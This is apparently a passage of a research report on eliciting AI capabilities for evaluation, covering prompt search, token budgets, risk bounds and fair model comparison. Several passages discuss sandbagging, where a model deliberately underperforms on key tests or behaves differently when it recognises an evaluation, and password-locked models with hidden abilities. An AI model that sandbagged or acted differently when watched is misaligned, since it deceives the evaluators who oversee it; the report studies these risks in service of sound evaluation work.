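Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the best lower confidence bound, which is its average score minus a penalty for varying between samples:

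average − z × σ/√K.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores, K is the number of samples and z sets the size of the penalty. Across the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, this rule did better than choosing the prompt with the highest average in six, worse in four and equally well in eight, so the evidence for it is weak.

A small tuning set can't reliably show which of two prompts is better when they perform similarly. Suppose one prompt is truly 2 points better than another, and the two give different results on 20% of questions. With 100 tuning questions, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, and the worse prompt will score higher about a third of the time. With 1,000 questions, this still happens about 8% of the time.

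Choosing the worse of two nearly equal prompts lowers the final score by only those 2 points. The greater danger is overinterpreting the result, for instance by concluding that a model works better with one wording when a different one would have scored higher on another 100 questions. With a small tuning set, it is better to test a few substantially different prompts, each aimed at a failure seen in the transcripts, than dozens of paraphrases. If two prompts are still close after testing, the shorter one is a reasonable choice because it costs less to run and is less likely to contain accidental hints.

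## What elicited and unelicited scores each support

After a prompt search, an evaluator has two scores for the same model: S(m, p0) under the plain prompt and S(m, p*) under the chosen one. Both are equally real, but they support different claims. S(m, p0) is poor evidence of what a determined user could get from the model. If a specialist spent two weeks writing p*, then S(m, p*) is poor evidence of what an ordinary user will get.

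### What "unelicited" can mean

Every run includes some prompting, because a model needs text to continue. Evaluators describe at least three conditions as plain, and a model can score differently under each.

An empty system prompt gives the model no standing instructions from the evaluator, although the chat template still adds its markers and a commercial provider may insert hidden text. A developer's default is whatever the developer supplies when the evaluator specifies nothing. For an open-weight model, this may be a line or two in the chat template, while a company's own chat application may have pages of instructions. A benchmark's stock prompt comes with the test and was written with the models of its time in mind. GPQA's, for example, already praises the model's intelligence.

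Suppose a model scores 66% after a search. The elicitation gap then depends on which plain condition the evaluator subtracts:

| Plain condition | Score | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Empty system prompt | 57% | 9 points |
| Benchmark's stock prompt | 60% | 6 points |
| Developer's default | 62% | 4 points |

The numbers are invented, but Hu and colleagues found a difference of this size when they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's default system prompt with an empty one.

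Scores also vary with the choice of plain agent software. METR, a research group that tests what AI agents can do, found that two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own very simple agent running on the same model. METR took this as a sign that slightly different prompting or software can easily reduce performance by accident.

A developer may have tried a hundred system prompts before settling on a default, in which case a score under that default reflects a good deal of elicitation, even though the evaluator did none. "Unelicited" can therefore mean at most that the evaluator ran the model under a named condition and did not look for a better one, and the word has no definite meaning if the condition isn't named. The description of the condition should also include the reasoning setting and the token limit, since a default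 for either can change a score more than the system prompt's wording does.

### Which claims each score can support

If a model reliably solves a task with even one permitted prompt, it can do the task, however little effort the evaluator made. The AI Security Institute capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens on a set of hacking tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still solved nearly all of the longest ones, so no better prompt is needed to show that they can do those tasks. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the institute keeps the cap so that results stay comparable, although it limits the models' success. A failure would therefore have been much harder to interpret, because the cap might have caused it.

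| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can do this task | Reliable success under either condition |
| A skilled user could get this result | An elicited score from a search that such a user could carry out |
| The model is below a risk threshold | An elicited score, plus reasons to think users won't do better |
| An ordinary user will get this result | A score under the prompt that this user's application supplies |
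| The model cannot do this task | More than a low score of either kind |

Published papers often make broader claims than their tests support. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim that omits the prompts, tools and settings used describes only a test configuration. Their database search found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, and they estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclose whether reasoning was on.

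Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of an imaginary clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis." The result may be accurate for that configuration. They did not rerun any of the tests, so their audit does not show how many of the broader conclusions are false.

### A cyber-risk assessment and a customer-service purchase

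Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into a company's network. Its evaluators use a plain prompt and a modest token limit, and the model fails every time. The model may have refused, stopped to ask for confirmation or run out of tokens, and a criminal with a weekend to work on it would keep trying after any of these.

A token limit alone can make an evaluation understate what a model can do. One of the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. No model the institute tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly reported that the attack was beyond every model. Long tasks are the first to exhaust a fixed budget, and they are also the tasks that matter most to the assessment.

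The government also needs a different statistic from the one a buyer needs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. If an attack works on 20% of independent attempts, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success, which the attacker can use if they can see which attempt worked. A buyer needs the average because a customer-service assistant that is right only 20% of the time is useless, even if it would eventually give a correct answer.

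Now suppose a bank wants an assistant that handles at least 85% of customers' questions correctly. It has three scores for a candidate model:

- 78% with the developer's default system prompt
- 86% with a system prompt that the bank's own staff wrote in two days
- 92% after a consultant tried 300 system prompts and also rewrote the customers' questions to make them clearer

The bank should base its decision on the 86% score. The 78% was measured with the default prompt, which the bank's product won't use. The 92% depends on rewriting users' messages, but real customers will write their own and the bank has no plans to rewrite them. If the bank used the consultant's system prompt without the rewriting, it would need a fourth score for that setup.

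A test of ordinary use may also need elicitation, because ordinary users often benefit from a developer's search for good prompts even though they don't search themselves. The International Network advises making the prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty resemble real use, which a bare prompt seldom does.

### The argument for searching

The case for elicitation in risk assessment has two premises and a conclusion:

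1. The risk from a model depends on what its users could get it to do.
2. A plain prompt often understates this.
3. Evaluators who assess risk should therefore search for better prompts and settings.

One objection to how evaluators apply the first premise is that they may get results no real user would. A team of specialists with a month, a large budget and a set of practice questions has resources that a typical criminal lacks. Evaluators can respond by matching the length of the search to the user, with a brief search to represent a novice and a long one to represent an expert group.

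In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the British institute worked before it took its present name in February 2025. Ideally, they write, it would elicit a model's capabilities several times, each time with only the tools and techniques that one kind of user would realistically have. In practice it elicited them once, with as many promising techniques as possible, to estimate an upper bound for highly skilled users. Another reason they give is that techniques now limited to experts may reach everyone through future chat applications. But they acknowledge that estimating only the upper bound is a compromise.

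The compromise is more useful when the upper bound is low, because the evaluator then has some reassurance about every kind of user. A high upper bound does not show whether a novice could get the same performance from the model, so a government that restricted the model because of it might be responding to a danger that only experts pose.

Overfitting could undermine the second premise, so the institute guarded against it with a separate test set. It is still unclear how large the understatement is when measured properly. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small shortfalls could compound. If each of nine settings preserves 95% of a model's performance, together they preserve 0.95⁹, or 63%. At 90% each, 39% remains. The calculation assumes that the settings act independently, but Gringras and Salahshoor point out that in reality one can compensate for another.

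Someone who accepts both premises may still think the search takes too much time, since evaluators who spend longer tuning one test have less time for others. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that, as a rule of thumb, they put more effort into elicitation when a new technique appears, when a model comes from an unfamiliar family, or when early results suggest that it may surpass the previous best.

*Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of work by the AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 for a run with a budget of 50 million tokens. At that price, a search that tests 20 prompts on 100 tasks with five repeats would take 10,000 runs and cost about $100,000. An evaluator could do most of the search with shorter runs and use the full token budget only for the last few prompts, but might then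 discard a prompt that only helps on long runs.

The hardest objection to answer is that a search has no clear end. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used at test time, roughly

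S ≈ a + b × log₁₀(C),

where C is the computation and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. Prompts have no obvious end either, since there is always another wording to try.

Evaluators can base the limit on elicitation effort on the claim they want to support. If the claim concerns a gang with $10,000 to spend, evaluators can stop once they have spent about that much. The result then supports a statement about that gang, at today's prices and with today's techniques. To allow for later improvements, METR's example protocol adds a safety margin to the measured result. The size of the margin should depend on how much elicitation usually raises scores.

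### How large the gap is

The AI Security Institute compares elicitation to a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. This comparison almost certainly comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reports that most of the techniques it reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. The paper gives five and twenty as thresholds that techniques exceeded, but the institute presents them as the ends of a range.

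Davidson and colleagues call their measure the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C reaches some score with the help of a technique, and a model without the technique would need computation C′ to match it, the gain is

C′/C.

Google's PaLM models illustrate this estimate. On GSM8K, asking the 62-billion-parameter model for step-by-step reasoning improved its score by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model used about 9 times as much training computation (540/62). The estimated gain from the prompt is therefore equivalent to about 9 times the training computation.

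The techniques go far beyond prompts:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; no significant improvement in translation | The same |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 times |
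| Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on some benchmarks, less on others | Up to 10 times |
| Agent software that explores many lines of action (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and having a trained checker pick one | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Further training on human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | The same |

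Only two of these are prompting techniques, and neither involves assigning a role, describing the situation or searching over system prompts. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results for models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, without running their own experiments. They have little confidence in any single estimate, though they think the estimates are informative together. They found smaller gains when they repeated the analysis for step-by-step reasoning on more recent models. A technique that matches the effect of extra training on one benchmark is also less useful than the training itself, which tends to improve a model at nearly everything. The figure is therefore a fair reason to take elicitation seriously, but a poor basis for estimating what a better system prompt would add.

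METR's 2024 experiments separate the developer's contribution from the evaluator's. METR assembled 195 moderately easy tasks for agents, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. With METR's simple agent, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's further training, and the version released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR gives the improvement as 26 percentage points, about as much as its best agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

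METR then tried to improve on the released model. It changed the prompts, added tools, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step and take the one rated highest by a second model, which was trained on 8,947 human ratings. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because METR made these changes together, the effect of the prompts can't be separated from that of the other changes.

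Released models may still have capability left to elicit despite this result. The intervals were about six points either way, so the data are compatible with a real gain of eight points, and METR expected substantial room for improvement. It had limited access to the model and left out several obvious techniques. It also spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, which probably made OpenAI's contribution look larger than it was. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence on prompts. Developers do much of the elicitation before release, and an evaluator's wording often adds only a modest amount.

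For models from 2025 and 2026, the larger measured gaps come from the token budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. Success on two software engineering benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* therefore recommends large budgets for evaluating recent models.

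Older models gained much less from extra tokens, because they lost track of what they had done and planned badly. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while the 20-hour cyber range required 60 times as many. The elicitation gap therefore varies between generations of models, so an evaluator cannot measure it on one generation and add it to the scores of the next.

Changes in prompt wording seem to help recent models less, and less consistently, than they helped older ones. In Giummarra and colleagues' experiments, an automatic search for better wording helped on competition mathematics but not on questions about supplied passages. A low score on a long task is more likely to result from a short budget than from a badly worded system prompt, so the budget is the first thing to check.

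### Why failed prompting does not prove inability

To prove that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator would have to show that every permitted prompt fails. Repeated runs of one prompt don't show this, because a model that fails every time with one prompt may still succeed with another. Evaluators also can't generalise statistically from the prompts they tried to the rest, because they chose prompts they happened to think of instead of drawing them at random.

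Researchers can test how much prompting misses by building models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to reveal certain abilities only in response to a password. They hid the abilities with an existing method and with a new one designed to be harder to undo. They then tried to recover the abilities with prompts, steering (directly changing the model's internal activity while it runs) and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

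On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the models with the new kind of lock. An evaluator who relied on prompts there would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't write the programs. Combining techniques helped, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

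The experiment shows that failed prompting can mislead, but not how often it does in practice. Researchers put the locks in these models, whereas an ordinary model that fails a programming task most likely can't do it. The difference in results between the two tasks is worrying for anyone who wants to generalise from multiple-choice tests to practical work.

Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness because it may teach the model to write the programs, in which case success doesn't show that the model could write them before. Evaluators can train the model on different tasks from those in the test, but if the tasks differ too much, the model could do its best in training and still hold back on the test. This distinction may matter less for a risk assessment, because if criminals can obtain the weights and fine-tune the model as cheaply as the evaluator did, the danger is the same whether the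 training revealed the ability or created it.

### When elicitation can bound risk

An elicited score is the best result that evaluators found, so a better one may exist. Risk assessors nevertheless want to use it as a ceiling. Let E be the set of prompts and settings that the evaluators tried and U the set that users will find. The elicited score is a ceiling on what users will achieve if

max over p in E of S(m, p) ≥ max over p in U of S(m, p).

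Evaluators can't check this directly because they don't know what is in U. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what evaluators would have to argue instead. It covers harm by users and by the model itself.

To measure how much harm users could do with a model, evaluators have to be at least as capable as those users. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and are probably more skilled. The contractors can't match everyone who publishes prompting and fine-tuning methods, but they can read the same publications as the terrorists and so keep up with them.

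The argument also requires the deployment to stay fixed. U grows as new techniques appear, so evaluators have to repeat the search. This is feasible while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond to an alarming result. Nobody can withdraw a model with open weights if a later discovery makes it more dangerous, so the evaluator has to forecast improvements instead.

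A model's own tendencies could also make it do worse in the test than in use. It might hold back on harmful tasks, or imitate how a person would do a task even when it has a better method. It might also deliberately underperform to seem safer than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can remove much of the general reluctance by training and testing a "helpful-only" version that complies with every request. Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model might sandbag only on the few tests that matter most and behave normally throughout the helpful-only training.

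Redwood Research judged that models at the time of its analysis were barely capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires, but each new generation needs to be reassessed. System prompts matter here because a prompt that describes the task as an exam or a safety test reveals that the model is being evaluated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such cues may change a model's behaviour, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A contextual prompt that helps with an ordinary benchmark could therefore undermine a test for dangerous abilities.

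Experiments with locked models give some evidence that an elicitation method works, but Redwood Research points out two limits. A model that underperforms for its own reasons may do so by a different mechanism than a locked model does. Researchers can also check only whether the method recovers abilities they already know about, so these experiments may not cover the most advanced abilities.

These conditions concern the elicitation. The evaluator also has to infer the real harm from results on the test tasks, and a score on a simulated network is only indirect evidence of how the model would perform on a hospital's actual network.

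### What the EU's Code of Practice asks

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns some of these ideas into commitments for developers of the most advanced models. Its drafters expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies. The Code is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

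Appendix 3.2 requires developers who sign to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of the test drawing out too little of the model's ability, and the risk of the model deceiving the evaluators, for example by sandbagging. Its examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools, agent software and more computation at test time. It doesn't mention roles or prescribe any wording.

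The Code also sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Elicitation must match what the relevant malicious users could manage, and it must match the expected context of use, such as the tools and software around the model. The Code therefore requires something like both the cyber assessment and the bank's test described earlier. One run may not meet both standards, because a malicious user may remove restrictions that the product's own system prompt imposes.

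The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines elicitation as working to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained." The word "likely" leaves room for judgement about how far to search. The Code is more specific about resources. Under the Code, evaluation teams should get the system prompt where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the results. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

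Those standards apply to the full risk assessment developers carry out before release. Lighter automated tests during development need not meet them, which partly answers the objection about cost. But a weakly elicited test may miss an improvement that should have prompted a fuller one.

Outsiders can do little to check whether developers comply. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees the rules, can ask for a detailed description of the evaluations, but developers only have to publish a summary, and only where risk assessment or mitigation requires it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the requirement with what eight developers had reported about models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. It could record that a report described flexible token limits in cyber tests. But to judge how hard a developer searched for a better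 prompt, a reader needs the number of prompts it tried and the model's score with the plain prompt, and the Code doesn't require developers to publish either.

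## What a fixed prompt costs a comparison

Giving every model the same prompt may leave all of them short of their elicited scores, and some further short than others. Only the unequal loss is prompt bias. If a prompt lowers every model's score by five points, the models' order and the gaps between them stay the same. An equal loss still matters to anyone comparing a score with a risk threshold or with human performance.

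### A score in four parts

To separate the two costs, write each score as a sum:

S(m, p) = μ + α(m) + β(p) + γ(m, p).

Here μ is the mean over all the models and prompts tested. The model effect α(m) is how far model m's own average lies above or below that mean, and the prompt effect β(p) is the same for prompt p. Whatever remains is γ(m, p), the prompt-model interaction. Under a single prompt, the gap between models A and B is

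S(A, p) − S(B, p) = α(A) − α(B) + γ(A, p) − γ(B, p).

Both μ and β(p) cancel, so without interaction the gap between the models is the same under every prompt, and so is their order. A prompt reverses the models' average order only if its interaction terms favour the weaker model by more than the difference in model effects.

Suppose two models get these scores under two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
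|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| Model B | 66 | 76 | 71 |
| Mean | 68 | 74 | 71 |

Model A leads by 4 points under prompt 1, 70 to 66. The models tie on their mean scores, and B leads by 4 when each model is judged by its best score, 76 to 72. Because the means are equal, both model effects are zero. The prompt effects are −3 and +3, so without interaction both models would score 68 under prompt 1 and 74 under prompt 2. Under prompt 1, A scores 2 points above that prediction and B scores 2 below. The signs reverse under prompt 2, so every interaction term is +2 or −2 points.

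If these are the only prompts the evaluator permits, each model's elicited score is the better of its two. Fixing prompt 1 then understates A by 2 points and B by 10. Both models lose at least 2 points, and B loses another 8, which is the prompt bias:

A's measured lead = A's elicited lead + (B's loss − A's loss) = −4 + (10 − 2) = 4.

The size of a prompt's bias depends on the reference it is measured against, so a claim such as "this prompt favours B by 4 points" is incomplete unless it names the reference. The models tie on the mean of the two prompts, and against that mean prompt 1 favours A by only 4 points and prompt 2 favours B by 4. Against the elicited scores, prompt 2 has no bias, because it is the best prompt for both models.

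Interaction can also appear when a prompt helps two models in the same way. Suppose a line about the answer format raises the share of readable answers from 80% to 95% for both models. One model is right on 90% of its readable answers and the other on 60%. The stronger model's score rises from 72% to 85.5%, and the weaker model's from 48% to 57%. The gap grows from 24 points to 28.5, although the line fixed the same fault equally often for both models and their ranking did not change. An evaluator who finds interaction should therefore check whether it changes any conclusion before calling the prompt unfair.

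Chance produces apparent interaction too. In the worked example, each term is a quarter of a sum and difference of four scores:

(70 − 72 − 66 + 76)/4 = 2.

If each score came from a separate set of 100 questions, the standard error of this figure would be about 2.3 points, larger than the interaction. Detecting a 2-point interaction at the usual 95% level would take roughly 500 questions per score, or fewer if every score came from the same questions.

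### Why a prompt suits one model better than another

Models are trained on different message formats, and some come with a default system prompt. In Hu and colleagues' tests, removing the default lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 4 points more than Qwen2.5-7B's. An evaluator who gave both models an empty system prompt would therefore shift the gap in Qwen's favour, even though both were treated identically.

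Built-in reasoning makes some instructions redundant, such as "Let's think step by step", and can make worked examples unnecessary too. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to its older o-series and GPT-4.1 models, recommends trying the o-series without worked examples first and warns that examples that don't closely match the instructions may produce poor results. Anthropic, by contrast, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer its models and expects well-chosen ones to improve accuracy. Five standard examples in a benchmark's prompt may therefore help one model family and have no effect on another.

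A request to see the reasoning can change which model answers. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, instructions to reproduce internal reasoning in the response can trigger a refusal, and an application with the recommended fallback then sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the answers scored as Fable 5's would then come from Opus 4.8. Without the fallback, each refusal would probably count as a wrong answer. Assigning a role can have a similar effect when one model declines questions outside its assigned field, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and another answers them.

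A scoring program that searches for the exact text "ANSWER: 1/2" could accept one model's correct answer and miss the same answer from another, because models format their answers differently. Anthropic's recent models write mathematics by default in LaTeX, a typesetting notation in which one half is `\frac{1}{2}`. OpenAI's o-series avoids Markdown, a notation that uses asterisks and hash signs for bold text and headings, unless the developer message begins with the line "Formatting re-enabled". GPT-6 Astra tends to use Markdown often.

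The settings used with a prompt also affect models differently. Evaluators often set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero because this makes answers more repeatable. But Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0, since lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting from requests to its GPT-6 models whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off on GPT-6 Astra. A rule of using temperature zero for every model would put Gemini 3 at a disadvantage and could not be applied to GPT-6 Astra.

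Effort settings are no easier to standardise. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the same level name doesn't correspond to the same amount of thinking across models. Fable 5.1 at medium effort roughly matches its predecessor, Fable 5, at lower cost. An evaluator who sets both models to "high" may therefore give one considerably more computation than the other.

### Instructions that conflict between models

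Developers publish advice for particular models, and some of it conflicts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, for example, contains a sample instruction to write in paragraphs and keep lists for special cases, because GPT-6 Astra tends to format heavily. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.1 to remove such instructions or replace them with a rule about when formatting is appropriate. Fable 5.1 already uses little formatting, so a ban can suppress structure that the content needs.

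| Instruction | Where the developer's advice supports it | Where the developer's advice goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Write in paragraphs and avoid most lists | GPT-6 Astra, which formats heavily | Claude Fable 5.1, which already formats lightly |
| Delegate to other agents whenever it could save time | GPT-6 Astra, which may delegate too little | Claude Opus 4.6, which may delegate work it could do faster itself |
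| Plan extensively before using tools | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5, which may overplan ambiguous tasks |
| Write out your reasoning | Claude models with thinking turned off | Claude Fable 5, which may refuse; the o-series, which doesn't need it |

A shared system prompt that included the lines in the left-hand column would follow the advice for some of these models and contradict it for others. Leaving those lines out would favour the models that don't need them.

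Models from the same company can also need different prompts. OpenAI warns that even snapshots of models in the same family can produce different results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that the company told developers not to treat GPT-5.5 as a drop-in replacement for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and to start again from the smallest prompt that works. Anthropic found that detailed instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. It also advises softening emphatic lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which may otherwise overuse the tool.

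A benchmark prompt that spells out every step for 2023 models may suit those models best. If so, keeping it fixed for years would make later models' improvement look smaller than it was. The effect may be slight between neighbouring versions, though, as Anthropic expects prompts for Fable 5 to work well on Fable 5.1 without changes.

This documentation is good evidence that models behave differently under the same instruction, but much weaker evidence that their test scores differ, because it is advice for people building applications and contains few measurements. In one of the few results Anthropic gives, an instruction to leave out unrequested work substantially reduced the extra changes and test files that Fable 5.1 produced, but did not measurably change how often it completed the task. Formatting advice probably matters little on a multiple-choice test with a tolerant scoring program,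 while advice about refusals or early stopping could matter a great deal.

Some instructions should also suit both companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic each supply wording to stop a model from asking permission for reversible steps the user has already requested. An evaluator running automated tests could put one such line in a shared prompt with little risk of conflict. But the companies' wording differs, and Anthropic attributes much of its version's effect to the opening, which tells the model that it is working autonomously and that nobody is watching in real time.

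### The case for a fixed prompt

The simplest argument for a fixed prompt is that it takes less work. Comparing ten models on 200 questions takes 2,000 answers. Trying 20 prompts per model on 145 tuning questions first would add 29,000. Someone would also have to read the failures and write new prompts for each model, which takes longer than running the tests.

A fixed prompt is also easier to reproduce. Another laboratory needs only the prompt and a list of settings, whereas a search depends partly on what particular people noticed in the transcripts. Even so, the reproduction will not be exact. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that answers vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests, and that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or degrees of compression.

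Using a single prompt makes favouritism harder, because an evaluator who chooses a separate prompt for each model can spend a week on one and an afternoon on another. But this protection depends on the evaluator choosing the prompt before seeing the results. In the worked example, someone who had seen all four scores could publish the results from prompt 1 to make A win or from prompt 2 to make B win, and truthfully say that both models received identical instructions. Bias can also be unintentional. An evaluator who writes and debugs a benchmark using one company's model will fix the faults that show up with that model, but may never see those that affect its competitors.

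The last argument for a fixed prompt is that it resembles ordinary use. A person who asks two chatbots the same question doesn't usually tailor it to each, and a business may replace the model behind its assistant but keep the system prompt. For these users, a model that works well only after careful prompting is the worse choice.

A comparison under a fixed prompt is less like what people experience in a developer's own application, because the developer has already adapted the system prompt to the model. Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic now publishes the system prompts for its consumer applications on a separate page for each model. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, an analysis in the Product Compass newsletter, reports that Claude Code gives Claude Opus 4.8 a system prompt of 830 words with memory on, down from 2,686, while Claude Sonnet 5 still gets 2,094 words. Running both models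 under one of these prompts would not reproduce what Claude Code users experience.

Even developers can misjudge what their own models need. Anthropic writes in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had been overconstraining Claude Code. In some requests from its staff's transcripts, the system prompt, other instruction files and the user contradicted one another about whether to write documentation or comments. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder. An outside evaluator who guesses at one prompt for models from ten companies is unlikely to do better.

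### Comparable scoring and comparable generation

The Network separates two things that a fixed protocol tends to combine. One is the evaluation of outputs, which should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. If a strict grader scores one model's essays and a lenient grader scores another's, the difference in scores is not reliable evidence of a difference in quality.

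How far evaluators should standardise the prompt format and settings used to generate outputs depends on their goal. The Network recommends holding these constant to test whether a specific prompt works better for a specific model. To measure what a model is capable of, evaluators have to elicit its best performance under suitable conditions, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better prompt.

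This distinction explains why people can disagree about whether the same table of scores is fair. A bank that has already written its system prompt and will not change it should test every candidate model under that prompt, because the interaction terms will affect the performance it gets. A researcher who wants to know which model is better at chemistry is not interested in any particular wording, so for that purpose the same terms are an error.

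Running the same scoring program on every answer does not guarantee comparable scores. The search for "ANSWER: 1/2", for example, rejects correct answers from only some models. For open-ended answers, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the British institute's staff check for this problem by comparing the share of answers that human experts mark correct with the share that the automated grader marks correct, for people and for different AI systems. When a new system arrives, experts typically grade 50 of its answers in each evaluation. An imperfect grader can still support a comparison if its errors do not favour one source of answers, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reported that staff had found no sign that grading models favoured their own output.

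The Network's position is guidance and leaves much to judgement. Its design principles draw on a draft that was opened to public comment in January 2026 and that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as preliminary. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed some objectives call for testing best-case performance and others for testing performance under expected use, but left open what evaluators with limited money and time should prioritise in elicitation. The Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a later answer from the Network's French member, who recommends first establishing what decision the results will inform, for whom, and what results would change it. On that advice, an inexpensive comparison under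 a fixed prompt may be enough when one model leads by 30 points, and of little use when two models are 3 points apart.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report from experience that optimising elicitation separately for each model is important. Some models responded particularly well to worked examples in the prompt, while others were sensitive to settings such as temperature. Their account is useful because they had run such tests for months, but they give no scores, so it does not show how many points models would have lost under a shared setup. The models they tested are also several generations older than those in use today. The recent developer guides suggest that models still need different treatment, though the differences have changed.

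### Same prompt or same effort

A fair comparison of two models can mean giving both the same prompt or making the same effort to find a good prompt for each. The first approach compares S(A, p) with S(B, p), where p is the fixed prompt. The second compares S(A, p*A) with S(B, p*B), where p*A and p*B are the best prompts found for A and B in equally long searches.

Using the same prompt for two models is unfair when the prompt was refined for only one of them. Suppose a company works for a month on a system prompt for its own model, raising the score from 68% to 76%, then runs a competitor's model with the same prompt and gets 72%. The company is comparing an elicited score with what is effectively an unelicited one. With a month of similar work, the competitor's model might have reached 78%. Publishing the prompt would let others reproduce the result exactly, but it would not make the comparison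 any less misleading.

Equal effort doesn't make a comparison fair when the evaluator knows one model family much better than another. Suppose a team has tested one company's models for three years and has never used another's, and it tries 20 prompts on a model from each. On the familiar model, even the early prompts avoid the common failures, and the team reaches 76%, within a point of what a much longer search would reach. On the unfamiliar model, the team spends most of its attempts learning how the model behaves and stops at 72%, though another 40 prompts would have brought it to 77%. The 4-point gap reflects the team's experience. It therefore makes sense that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen spend more time on unfamiliar families, even though this breaks the rule of equal effort.

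Effort is also hard to define. If one model costs five times as much per answer, equal spending gives it a fifth as many trials, while equal numbers of prompts give it five times the budget. Neither choice is obviously right, although equal spending seems fairer if the claim is about what a user with a fixed sum could get. Automatic search makes it easier to match the number of trials and reduces the role of the team's experience. But a language model writes the new prompts, and it may be better at writing for some models than for others.

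Equal effort is still the better standard for claims about capability, because more work can reduce its error. As the searches get longer, both models should approach the best scores they can reach, and the evaluator's head start with one of them matters less. Adding questions to a test with a fixed prompt shrinks the standard error but doesn't change the interaction, so in the worked example a million questions would only make the evaluator more certain that A leads by 4 points under prompt 1.

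## Evidence that prompt choice changes model rankings

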